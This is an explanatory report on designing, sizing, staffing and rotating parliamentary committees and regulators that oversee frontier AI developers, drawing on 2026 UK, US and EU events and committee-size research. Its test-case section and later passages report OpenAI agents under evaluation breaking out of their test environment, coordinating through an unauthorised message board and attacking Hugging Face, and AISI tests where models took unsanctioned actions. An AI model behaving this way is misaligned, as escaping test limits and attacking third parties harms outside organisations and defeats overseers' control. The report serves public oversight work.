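# How to size, staff and rotate legislative committees and other public bodies that oversee frontier AI developers

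## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and what has to be decided

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them, and when British MPs wanted to question the industry in October 2026, they called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Far more public bodies oversee these companies, including committees of elected legislators, regulators, panels of outside specialists and the research offices that serve parliaments. Most of these bodies are older than large language models, and they differ widely in what they can force a company to do.

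Anyone who sets up or judges such a body has to consider how many people should sit on it, who should work for them, and how long anyone should stay. The answers depend partly on the kind of body, since a committee that can only ask questions needs different people from a regulator that can halt a product.

### Four kinds of body

A legislative committee is a group of elected members who hold hearings, ask for documents, publish reports and, in many legislatures, handle bills. In the US Congress, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and anyone who defies it risks a contempt charge. Committees differ in who may sign the order. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, noted in a May 2026 guide for congressional staff that the chair of the Senate's homeland security and governmental affairs committee can now issue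 subpoenas without the consent of the senior member from the other party. The chair of the Senate commerce committee wants the same power.

House of Commons committees have a formal power to send for people and papers, but they usually ask instead of using it. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, a report on the October hearing by the radio station LBC, uses both "summoned" and "invited" for the same request. "Invited" is more accurate, because the committee gave the firms until 29 September to say whether they would send anyone.

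Committees of this sort cannot fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. That takes a regulator, typically a board or commission of appointed people who make binding decisions under a statute. The US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority are examples. A regulator can do only what its statute allows. British regulators, for example, have no power to test an AI system before its release or to block the release, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a press release from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights.

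An expert panel is a group of specialists appointed to give advice. In 2023 the British government recruited seven of them for its Frontier AI Taskforce, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK's Frontier AI Taskforce* describes their job as sharing advice in their own fields. They had no power to compel developers to cooperate, and the taskforce's access to models depended on promises from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

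A support agency is a permanent non-partisan office that does research or audits for a legislature. It makes no decisions, but it can help legislators ask better questions. For example, the House of Commons Library published Elizabeth Rough's *AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the risks and to who governs them, on 12 October, the day before the developers appeared.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) fits none of these descriptions. The government founded it in 2023 to test models, and it holds much of the state's expertise on them, but it is not a regulator, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. In January 2025 ministers said they would put it on a statutory footing (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Twenty months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that it still had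 no statutory power.

### Questioning the companies and questioning their regulators

A committee usually reaches developers by questioning the companies and the agencies that deal with them. The hearing of 13 October 2026 did both in one sitting. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees first explained why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of the four developers and asked them how they work with AISI. AISI and senior officials appeared last, so members could compare each account with the one before it.

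A committee has good reasons to use both routes. Company witnesses know the most about their own systems, but they also have the most to lose from being candid. An agency's staff can follow a developer all year, which no legislator with constituents and a dozen other subjects can do. But an agency may lack powers or become captured, meaning that it serves the interests of those it oversees. A committee that hears only from the agency has little chance of noticing either problem.

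The value of the indirect route depends on the agency's powers over firms. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee examined AI in finance largely through the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England. The Independent's *UK financial system 'may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents'* reports that the MPs criticised a "wait and see" approach and told both regulators to run AI stress tests. Those regulators have legal powers over banks, so a committee can influence firms by pressing them. For frontier models, the equivalent agency is AISI, which relies entirely on developers' goodwill. Committees therefore need to rely more on questioning developers directly than they do in banking.

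### What exists in December 2026

Few of the bodies now watching frontier developers owe their existence to AI.

| Body | Where it sits | Created for AI? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least sixteen committees | US Congress | No | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, draft bills |
| House AI Task Force | US House, previous Congress only | Yes | Study and recommend |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | UK House of Commons | No | Question and recommend |
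| Science and Technology Committee | UK House of Commons | No | Question and recommend |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Both UK Houses | No | Question, recommend, check bills against human rights |
| AI Security Institute | UK government | Yes | Test models that developers agree to share |
| AI Office | European Commission | Yes | Supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| Internal market and civil liberties committees | European Parliament | No | Question officials, amend legislation |

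The American figure is a count of committees. The Future of Life Institute lists eight Senate and seven House committees that deal with AI, but omits the House Oversight Committee, which has also taken up the subject. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April roundtable held by one of that committee's subcommittees, where members worried about federal workers' chatbots, pornographic fakes, the war with Iran, energy use and whether the industry was "engineering our own destruction". Authority over single agencies is also split. The bureau that controls chip exports answers to the banking committee in the Senate and the foreign affairs committee in the House.

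*Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (AFP, in The Straits Times) describes responsibility scattered across committees that rarely act together, which is one reason some people propose a new committee. In August 2026, the executive branch introduced a pre-release security review of advanced models, but it is voluntary and its terms remain unclear.

After Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, ministers announced the abolition of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its duties went to the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Commons committees mostly shadow departments, so they changed too. The business committee took on the enlarged department. The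 science committee continues separately under its older name, and the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) shows it publishing evidence in late September. But its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, as Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reports.

Two British committees then called for a new regulator within about two months of each other. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to twelve members drawn from the Commons and the Lords, reported on 14 September. It argued that British law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment, which puts the burden on those who use a system rather than those who designed it, and that the rules are scattered by sector and type of harm. The committee therefore wants a single independent oversight body, set up by statute, that would write codes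 of practice, require transparency, take complaints and punish wrongdoing.

Not every witness agreed that the law falls short. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. This supports leaving AI to existing regulators, but it covers only privacy and comes from a regulator that might lose responsibilities to a new body.

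The eleven-member Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a deployment, and calls for a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce their decisions.

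The two committees, neither of which can bind the government, agree on a statutory body but would give it different jobs. The human rights committee's version would hear concerns about any use of AI, including an automated decision on one person's case. The business committee's version would focus on designated high-risk systems and the companies that build them. The first body would need many more caseworkers than the second, which would need people who can read a model evaluation.

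A third British committee on AI, the AI Cabinet Committee, is a group of ministers who take decisions for the whole government. It belongs to the executive that Parliament scrutinises, so it is not part of the oversight discussed here. Burnham, who will chair it, announced it around the start of December in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It is easy to mistake for a parliamentary committee because he announced it to the Liaison Committee, which does belong to Parliament. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* explains that the Liaison Committee brings together the chairs of the specialist committees, in this case to question the prime minister.

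The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body legal power over developers. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a model off the market, and from August 2026 it can impose fines. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, so it isn't run by an independent commission. A board of national representatives coordinates and advises, and a scientific panel can alert the office to risks.

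### A test case: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and data. Agents are models that can take actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment and connected to the internet, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that several of them had got past the limits of the test by communicating through an unauthorised message board (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

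To question OpenAI usefully about this incident, an overseer needs to know what a test environment is supposed to block, how the agents came to share an unapproved channel, and why a model under test would attack a third party. The overseer also needs to know that the incident happened during an evaluation, a stage that British law hardly covers. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the human rights committee's concern about AI escaping human control drew on the same incident.

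Legislators also took weeks or months to respond to the breach. It happened in July, and Onwurah wrote to the minister on 4 September, at least five weeks later. In the House of Commons letter, she asked what reporting rules apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough, and requested a reply by 18 September. Congress returned from recess on 14 September. OpenAI appeared before the business committee on 13 October, roughly three months after the attack.

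Three months is not slow for a legislature, but no plausible committee could act fast enough to contain a breach while it was under way. A committee can find out afterwards whether somebody else was able to act in time, and change the law if nobody was. A regulator or an institute with access to the developer would need to hear about a breach within hours or days. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which suggests how fast ministers think reporting can be.

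### Size, staffing and rotation

Size is the number of people who sit on the body and make its decisions. Staffing covers the permanent employees who work for them and the outside specialists who advise them. Rotation is the planned replacement of members, inspectors or assessors after a set time. It can use a term cap, which limits how long one person may serve, or staggered terms, which end at different times so that only part of the body changes at once.

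These choices matter because they affect workload, independence and retained knowledge. Workload, the volume of hearings, documents and incidents that falls on each person, is already heavy. The business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, covers a whole department's spending and policy as well as AI, and its AI report was its eleventh of the session. When the House of Representatives returned in September, it had four legislative days left before the election campaign.

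Independence is the ability to reach and publish a judgement that a developer, or a government trying to attract one, will dislike. In her letter, Onwurah raised the case of the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, who had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic and meant to keep both posts. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether the government would ever judge a conflict too serious to manage by having the person step back from particular decisions.

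Retained knowledge is what the body still knows and can use after people leave. Departures are routine. Justin Madders was one of the seven MPs at the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) session on AI in July, but by November he was no longer on the membership list. Sometimes people take their knowledge to another post where it is useful. Jay Obernolte co-chaired the House AI Task Force and now chairs the subcommittee that questioned the White House science adviser about AI in January, as Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) shows. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) shows the same subcommittee taking up AI again on 1 December. A body can also lose the use of what it knows without anyone leaving. Onwurah's committee had already reported on governing AI and had put detailed questions about Hugging Face to the minister, but ten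 days after her letter the Commons was due to hand the main remit to other MPs.

The hardest conflict among these aims is over how long people should serve. An inspector who has spent five years overseeing one developer knows which records the company keeps and which of its assurances have failed before. But the same inspector has relied on the company's engineers for access, may have come to see problems as they do, and may want a job there. Rotating people sooner weakens those ties but also loses some of the expertise. AISI is only three years old, and the other bodies created for AI offer no better evidence on the best length of service. Most of the usable evidence comes from intelligence committees, nuclear inspectorates, bank supervisors and auditors. Applying it to AI takes some care, because a reactor changes much less in five years than a frontier model does, and what its inspector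 learned at the start is more likely to still be true.

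## Choosing the form of the committee

A legislature that wants to oversee frontier developers more closely can keep the work in its existing committees, add a subcommittee to one of them, or create a new select or joint committee. Members of the US Congress argued over these options through the autumn of 2026. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and if its leaders create nothing, the current committees will keep responsibility for AI.

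### What each form can do

The usual arrangements in Congress are these:

| | Standing committee | Subcommittee | Select committee | Joint committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks members | The chamber, from party lists | The parent committee, from its own members | The Speaker in the House; usually party leaders in the Senate | Each chamber's leaders, for their own side |
| How long it lasts | Permanent | Usually two years, then the parent decides again | As its founding resolution states; in the House, two years unless renewed | As its founding measure states |
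| Subpoenas | Yes | Often only with the parent committee's approval | If the resolution grants them | If the founding measure grants them |
| Bills | Can send them to the floor | Can send them to the parent committee | Usually cannot handle them | Usually cannot handle them |

Some committees depart from these defaults. The two intelligence committees have "select" in their titles but are permanent and handle bills. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress abolished in 1977, could send bills to both chambers. The drafters of a resolution for an AI committee can therefore propose a longer life or broader powers than the table shows, if the chamber will vote for them.

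Access to secrets depends less on the committee's form. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance to see classified material, but the executive branch holds most of it and decides how much to share. Committee staff do need clearances, and the committee needs a secure room. A new select committee would have to arrange all this before it could learn anything that the intelligence committees don't already know. Commercial secrets are easier to demand, since a company can't refuse a subpoena merely because a document contains a trade secret. But a developer that fears leaks will resist, so the committee should settle early who may read unreleased test results, where, and whether anyone may take copies.

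Even a committee with good access to information may not get to use it. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained on 30 November that the committee's own chairman had kept it out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel. Himes argued that regular intelligence briefings made the committee "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

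A committee's chair controls the agenda, the hearings and usually the subpoenas, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). The chair of the House Oversight Committee need only consult the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, and National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) considers this requirement almost meaningless as a limit. A founding resolution that grants subpoena power should therefore also state who may sign subpoenas, because a chair who can issue them alone does not need the other party's agreement, even on a bipartisan committee.

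In the British Parliament, select committees scrutinise policy but do not amend bills. A new AI select committee would therefore not take bills away from other committees, though it might ask the same executives the same questions as the business, science and human rights committees.

### Using the committees that exist

Existing congressional committees can advance AI bills. The Senate's homeland security committee has advanced one that would require developers to evaluate and guard against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, according to the Future of Life Institute. The House Science Committee took up ten AI bills in a single markup, a session in which members amend bills and vote on them. One of the bills covered reporting flaws in AI systems, as Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, noted in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement*. A select committee without power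 over bills would have to persuade these committees to act on its findings.

They can also investigate. In early December the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees chip exports, publicly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The weakness is that each committee sees only its own part of AI, and none has to judge whether a developer's safety claims make sense as a whole.

A subcommittee can take on that task with little setup. The parent committee can create one without a vote of the full chamber, and the members already know the parent's procedures and the agencies it oversees. But a subcommittee can act only within its parent's jurisdiction, and whether it works on AI may depend on who chairs it. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a subcommittee he chairs, whose official subject is disaster management, was investigating the Hugging Face breach. Hawley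 is a Republican, and Democrats will control the Senate from January, so a new chair will decide whether the investigation continues.

A subcommittee without a defined task may also lose focus. AP reported that at the House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable in April, the same member who opened with praise for the industry later asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms. That is a fair question from a legislator whose constituents need jobs, but a poor start for an inquiry into those firms. A written remit would have given the chair grounds to move on.

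### The proposals for a new committee

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's leaders in a letter on 9 September 2026 to create a bipartisan select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. His office's press release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, links the request to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that companies were rushing to build systems that could improve themselves and destroy humanity.

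Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, also a Democrat, followed with a letter on 24 September. He cited the July incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models took unsanctioned actions against people and organisations. He warned colleagues not to assume that every prediction about AI would come true. His proposed committee would hold hearings, develop policy recommendations and coordinate the Senate's work on AI, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, adds that it would bring in technical expertise. Luján did not propose a membership or a detailed jurisdiction.

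Luján promised that the committee would "complement, not displace" the existing ones. He also argued that task forces, caucuses and working groups cannot replace a standing institution that builds up expertise and produces legislation. A select committee would be such an institution only if the Senate made it permanent and let it handle bills. But handling AI bills would displace other committees, so Luján's colleagues would have to choose between his two aims.

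In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his endorsement from the two Democrats competing to lead the Senate, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, while he pressed both for a "day one plan" on AI regulation. He proposed a select committee to consolidate the discussion, and his priorities included strong requirements for outside evaluation of AI systems. Van Hollen supported the idea but spoke of a joint committee, because AI affects so many areas of life. An Associated Press story carried by the Florida station WFTV reports both positions and the objections of several committee heads.

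Shortly before Gallego sent his letter, Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster met the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to discuss a House select committee if their party won the chamber. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, attributes this account to unnamed people.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, prefers a joint select committee, a temporary body with members from both chambers. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, it argues that automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors, poses a danger so urgent that Congress should act decisively.

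With a joint committee, developers would answer one set of questions, and senators and representatives would work from the same evidence when writing laws. The two chambers could also share one technical staff, which matters when few people can interpret a model evaluation. But a joint committee is the only one of the four forms that both chambers must agree to create, so it is poorly suited to an urgent problem unless their leaders already agree.

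### Who objects, and why

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". He has an obvious interest in keeping AI, but any chair would, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell will probably replace him in January.

His objection serves his own interests, but it also has merit. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have said they hope to make progress on a bill she is drafting, which would require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Moving AI to a new committee during these talks could mean starting again with different members. But the objection applies to a committee that takes over bills, and is much weaker against the coordinating body Luján described.

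Two senators in line to chair committees under the Democrats were noncommittal. Ron Wyden, who will chair Finance, wanted "to see the specifics" and to know which topics the committee would cover. Bernie Sanders, who is likely to chair the health, education and labour committee, said that AI must be a priority whatever form the work takes. Wyden's request is reasonable, because Hickenlooper wanted to consolidate the discussion while Luján wanted to coordinate it. Chairs would have to give up bills under the first plan but only share information under the second, so they can't sensibly support "a select committee" without knowing which plan is meant.

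On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader by 38 votes to 12 (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). The losing candidate had publicly backed a joint committee. Before the vote, Schumer's spokeswoman had said that he was working closely with the incoming committee heads on an AI agenda, which suggests that he means to rely on them. Three days after the vote, lawmakers still had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*).

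Democrats can create a committee more easily in the House than in the Senate. They will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats, and a simple majority can create a select committee in the rules package the House adopts in January. According to National Law Review, party leaders will probably make most such decisions informally in the weeks beforehand. In the Senate, Democrats will hold 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate if opponents try to block a resolution. A Senate committee therefore needs some Republican support, and a joint committee needs both that support and a House majority. If either chamber insisted on creating the joint committee by statute, President Trump could veto the bill.

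### What earlier temporary bodies left behind

Congress has already tried lighter arrangements. The Bipartisan House Task Force on AI, which Lieu led with the Republican Jay Obernolte, published a report in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, as Obernolte recounts in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*. The recommendations included a permanent legal basis for a national computing resource for researchers and more work on the science of evaluating AI.

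The task force could not send a bill to the floor, so its recommendations depended on members who sat elsewhere. Obernolte introduced a bill on the computing resource and planned another to formalise the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. When the House Science Committee took up its ten bills, Lofgren credited both the task force and the committee with exploring the subject in depth. But the Wall Street Journal judged that, by September 2026, working groups and new committees had produced only basic proposals and road maps on AI.

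The two parties also stopped learning together. In December 2025 House Democrats set up their own commission on AI and the economy, with "key roles" for Democrats from the task force (Route Fifty, *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*, 2025). Such a body can prepare a party for government, but Republicans who had served on the task force gained nothing from its work. Some members still want a shared forum. A bill led in the House by Obernolte and the Democrat Sara Jacobs would create a bipartisan commission on AI and the economy, with an interim report due within seven months (MeriTalk, *House companion proposal aims to launch commission to study AI, US jobs*). That commission would mostly study jobs, education and competitiveness, so it would add little to the oversight of developers.

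The Senate's experiment was more private. In 2023 Schumer organised nine "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives and others spoke to senators behind closed doors. In 2024 the bipartisan working group he had formed published a report recommending spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses governments' AI policies, asked Schumer at the time to open the meetings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that executives got extraordinary access while neither the press nor the public could check the executives' claims. They also object that the report had little on guardrails. Schumer blamed Republicans for the failure of the bills that followed, but Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because few people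 outside the room understood the proposals or why they mattered.

That last claim is hard to establish. Hickok had testified at a public House hearing in March 2023, before the forums began, and Congress passed no law on frontier models after that either. Their complaint about the missing record is more convincing. The Senate released no comprehensive account of the discussions, so a committee that questions the same companies in 2027 can't readily compare their answers with what they told senators in 2023. This is a serious loss for a body that is supposed to retain knowledge, and it would have taken little effort to avoid.

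There is still a case for closing some sessions. A developer shouldn't have to describe an unrepaired security flaw in public, and officials can't discuss intelligence publicly. The Straits Times reported that Schumer asked in September 2026 for a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Witnesses may also admit more when no cameras are present. But these reasons don't justify hiding an executive's opinion on whether Congress should regulate the industry. Rotenberg, who testified before the 9/11 Commission, and Hickok point out that the commission recognised the value of public hearings even on national security.

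A founding resolution could make open hearings the default, list the grounds for closing one, and require a transcript of every closed session. The committee could later publish the parts of the transcripts that are no longer sensitive, and new members could read the rest.

### Why form comes before size

The number of members a committee needs depends on its purpose. A committee meant to coordinate legislation needs members who can speak for the committees that will handle the bills. The House Democrats' commission, for example, included Lofgren and Frank Pallone because they were the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. In the Senate, taking one member of each party from each of the eight committees that deal with AI would already produce a committee of sixteen.

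Members who chair other committees can influence legislation but have very little time, and investigating a developer takes a lot of it. To establish how hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face, members would have to read technical reports, question engineers, and go back to them when their answers conflicted. Someone who chairs another committee is unlikely to keep that up for more than a few weeks. A smaller group with fewer other duties could, but its members might lack the standing to get their recommendations into a bill.

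Luján's list of tasks includes both coordination and investigation. A single committee could do both if it left most of the coordination to staff, who would meet regularly with their counterparts on other committees, and kept its seats for members prepared to investigate. This would probably serve the Senate better than giving every interested committee a seat. The new committee would need its own subpoena power and cleared staff, while Commerce and the other standing committees would keep jurisdiction over legislation. The resolution could also require those committees to respond to the new committee's recommendations by a fixed date, so that they could not ignore a report they disliked.

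If the immediate aim is to pass a testing law, the existing committees are the better choice. They already have drafts and the power to send bills to the floor, whereas a new committee would spend its first months hiring staff. Leaders who also want an investigation can ask for a select committee and still let the bill go ahead in Commerce.

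## Setting the number of members

A committee needs enough members to get through its work, but with too many, each member has less time to question witnesses and less reason to prepare. Simple arithmetic on the workload gives a minimum size. The maximum depends on how people behave in groups, and the evidence on that is weaker.

### How many members the work requires

Members can share out some of their work. One of them can read a developer's safety report, for example, and brief the others. But everyone has to attend the main hearings, read the draft report and vote on it. Let *D* be the hours of work per year that members can divide among themselves, *S* the hours that every member must put in, and *H* the hours that each member has available. A committee of *n* members can keep up if

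*D*/*n* + *S* ≤ *H*

or, rearranged, if *n* ≥ *D*/(*H* − *S*).

Suppose, for illustration, that each year a committee assesses six developers twice and examines twelve incidents. Each assessment takes 20 hours and each incident takes 30, so the total, *D*, is 240 + 360 = 600 hours. Each member has 160 hours a year, or about three a week. If hearings, common reading and votes take 100 of those hours, each member has 60 left for assessments and incidents, so the committee needs 600 / 60 = 10 members.

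The number of members needed is very sensitive to *S*. If *S* rises from 100 to 130, each member has only 30 hours left and the committee needs twenty members. At 150 it needs sixty. At 160 or more, no number is enough, because joint work takes up all of each member's time.

Adding seats is therefore a poor way to deal with a crowded calendar. With *S* at 130, either cutting 30 hours of joint meetings or hiring staff to take over half of the divisible work would reduce the minimum from twenty members to ten.

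Some safeguards also require more members. A chair might want one member from each party on every assessment and incident, so that neither party can suppress a finding. That doubles *D* to 1,200, and with *S* at 100 the committee needs twenty members instead of ten.

*H* is easy to overestimate, because legislators have many other duties. The rules that House Republicans drew up for the Congress of 1995 limited each member to two committees and four subcommittees, according to the Wilson Center, so a member could still sit on six bodies. If each member of the committee in the example had 110 hours a year instead of 160, the committee would need sixty members.

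A committee of ten would also have no slack. If one member left, the other nine would each need 167 hours. With eleven members, the committee could lose one and still keep up.

So far *S* has been a fixed number, but it usually grows with the committee. In the US House of Representatives, each committee member normally gets five minutes to question witnesses. If a committee holds 36 hearings a year, one extra member adds three hours to everybody's total. Suppose that the rest of the joint work takes 70 hours, so that *S* = 70 + 3*n*. The yearly load on each member is then:

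| Members | Hours on assessments and incidents | Hours of joint work | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 85 | 205 |
| 10 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| 14 | 43 | 112 | 155 |
| 20 | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| 30 | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| 54 | 11 | 232 | 243 |

On these figures, any number from ten to twenty would work, and a committee of fourteen would give each member the lightest load. In a committee of 54, the size of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, each member would spend 162 hours a year on rounds of questions, nearly all of them asked by colleagues. Few legislators would sit through that, and the rest would leave after their own turn and miss most of the evidence.

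Anyone using the formula should replace these assumptions with real figures. The clerk of an existing committee could log members' hours for three months, separating joint work from work that one member did on behalf of the others.

### Whether a larger committee judges better

The classic argument for large committees comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose members vote on a question with a right answer, such as whether a developer's safeguards would have stopped a particular attack. Suppose also that each member has a 0.6 chance of being right, and that nobody's mistakes depend on anyone else's. A majority vote is then right with probability 0.68 with five members, 0.75 with eleven and 0.83 with twenty-one.

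If each member is more likely to be wrong than right, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. When each member has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of an eleven-member committee is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of a twenty-one-member committee about 17% of the time. Legislators could easily be more likely wrong than right on a technical question if a confident witness had misled them.

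Independence is an even harder condition to meet. Members of a committee hear the same witnesses and read the same briefing, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that everyone errs together. The members are then worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The formula is exact for averaging numerical estimates and only approximate for votes, but it shows how quickly the benefit runs out. With *r* at 0.3, five members count as 2.3, eleven as 2.75 and twenty-one as 3. Sixty members, the maximum for the EU's scientific panel on AI, count as 3.2. No committee, however large, would reach 3.4.

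Reducing the correlation helps far more than adding seats. If *r* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, eleven members count as 5.5 independent members. A chair could try to reduce it by sending members to different sources before they compare notes. One might talk to a developer's engineers, another to former employees and a third to the AI Security Institute.

PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision-making* (2014), a Princeton University release, describes research in which smaller groups tended to decide more accurately when they faced a variety of factors, while larger groups could focus too much on only some of the information.

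Committees that oversee AI get much of their information from experts who want a certain outcome, which poses a particular problem for setting their size. The working paper *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* models an expert who tries to sway a committee that decides by majority vote. In that model, society never gains from having more than five members. If the expert's interests match the members' closely enough, one member is as good as any larger number. The model has only one expert, though, so a committee that also hears from a developer's critics may benefit more from extra members.

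### Why members of large committees prepare less

Condorcet's theorem takes each member's chance of being right as given. But that chance depends on preparation, which takes time a legislator could spend on something else.

Mukhopadhaya (2003) applied this point to juries in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*. Paying close attention takes effort from the individual juror, but everyone benefits from the better verdict. In a larger jury, each juror's attention matters less, so jurors are more tempted to rely on the others. If enough of them do, a larger jury can decide worse than a smaller one.

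Members' incentive to read model evaluations carefully weakens quickly as a committee grows, because a vote changes the result only when the other members split evenly. If each member is right with probability 0.6, the others split evenly 35% of the time in a committee of five, 20% in a committee of eleven and 12% in a committee of twenty-one.

Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, found that committee members gather less information than would be best for the group, because information benefits every member, whoever gathers it. Persico also found that requiring a large majority to change the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough. Drafters who want an AI committee to act only with broad agreement should therefore first make sure that its members have accurate information.

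Paying members for their effort does not remove the case for a small committee. *Appointed learning for the common good* studies a population that delegates a decision to a committee and uses payments to encourage its members to learn. It finds that a small committee is the most likely to choose correctly if full learning is possible.

These mathematical models leave out some of what motivates real legislators, such as ambition, curiosity and fear of public embarrassment. The problem also eases if members agree in advance who will study what. Members who don't study a question then do little harm, although they don't improve the decision. In practice, a chair can name one member as the lead on each developer and publish the list, so that if the committee misses a warning in a safety report, everyone will know who was supposed to read it.

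The 9/11 Commission applied the same reasoning to intelligence committees. It favoured small ones, with seven or nine members in each chamber, so that each member would feel more responsible for the work.

### What experiments and central banks add

Some of the best evidence on committee size comes from research on central banks, many of which set interest rates by committee. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) had 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley, set interest rates for a simulated economy. Each round lasted twenty simulated quarters, and the students saw unemployment and inflation figures before choosing each quarter's rate. At some point in the first ten quarters, a lasting shock hit the economy, and the students had to spot it among random fluctuations. They lost points for missing the unemployment and inflation targets and for every change in the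 interest rate. Each student played twelve rounds alone, then twelve in a group of four or eight, then twelve more alone.

Groups scored 86.6 out of 100 on average, and individuals 81.1. In the pair's earlier experiment at Princeton, groups of five scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. In both experiments, groups waited for no more data than individuals did before changing the rate.

Going from four members to eight made much less difference. The larger groups scored 2.3 points higher, but they also happened to have better players. After adjusting for how well members had done alone, Blinder and Morgan estimated the advantage at 1.3 points, a gap that would arise by chance about 8% of the time if size had no effect. When they also accounted for the best player in each group, the advantage shrank to 1.0 point and was no longer statistically significant.

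Members' ability mattered much more than group size. Size alone explained about 3% of the variation in group scores, while size and members' average ability together explained 24%. A legislature should therefore probably choose three better members over three additional ones.

The larger groups were also slightly more patient, making about 0.27 fewer interest rate changes per game. Blinder and Morgan think this partly explains the higher scores, but the charges avoided by making fewer changes come to only about 0.14 points. Patience is also less clearly useful to a committee that investigates companies, because the committee sometimes has to drop one line of inquiry quickly and start another.

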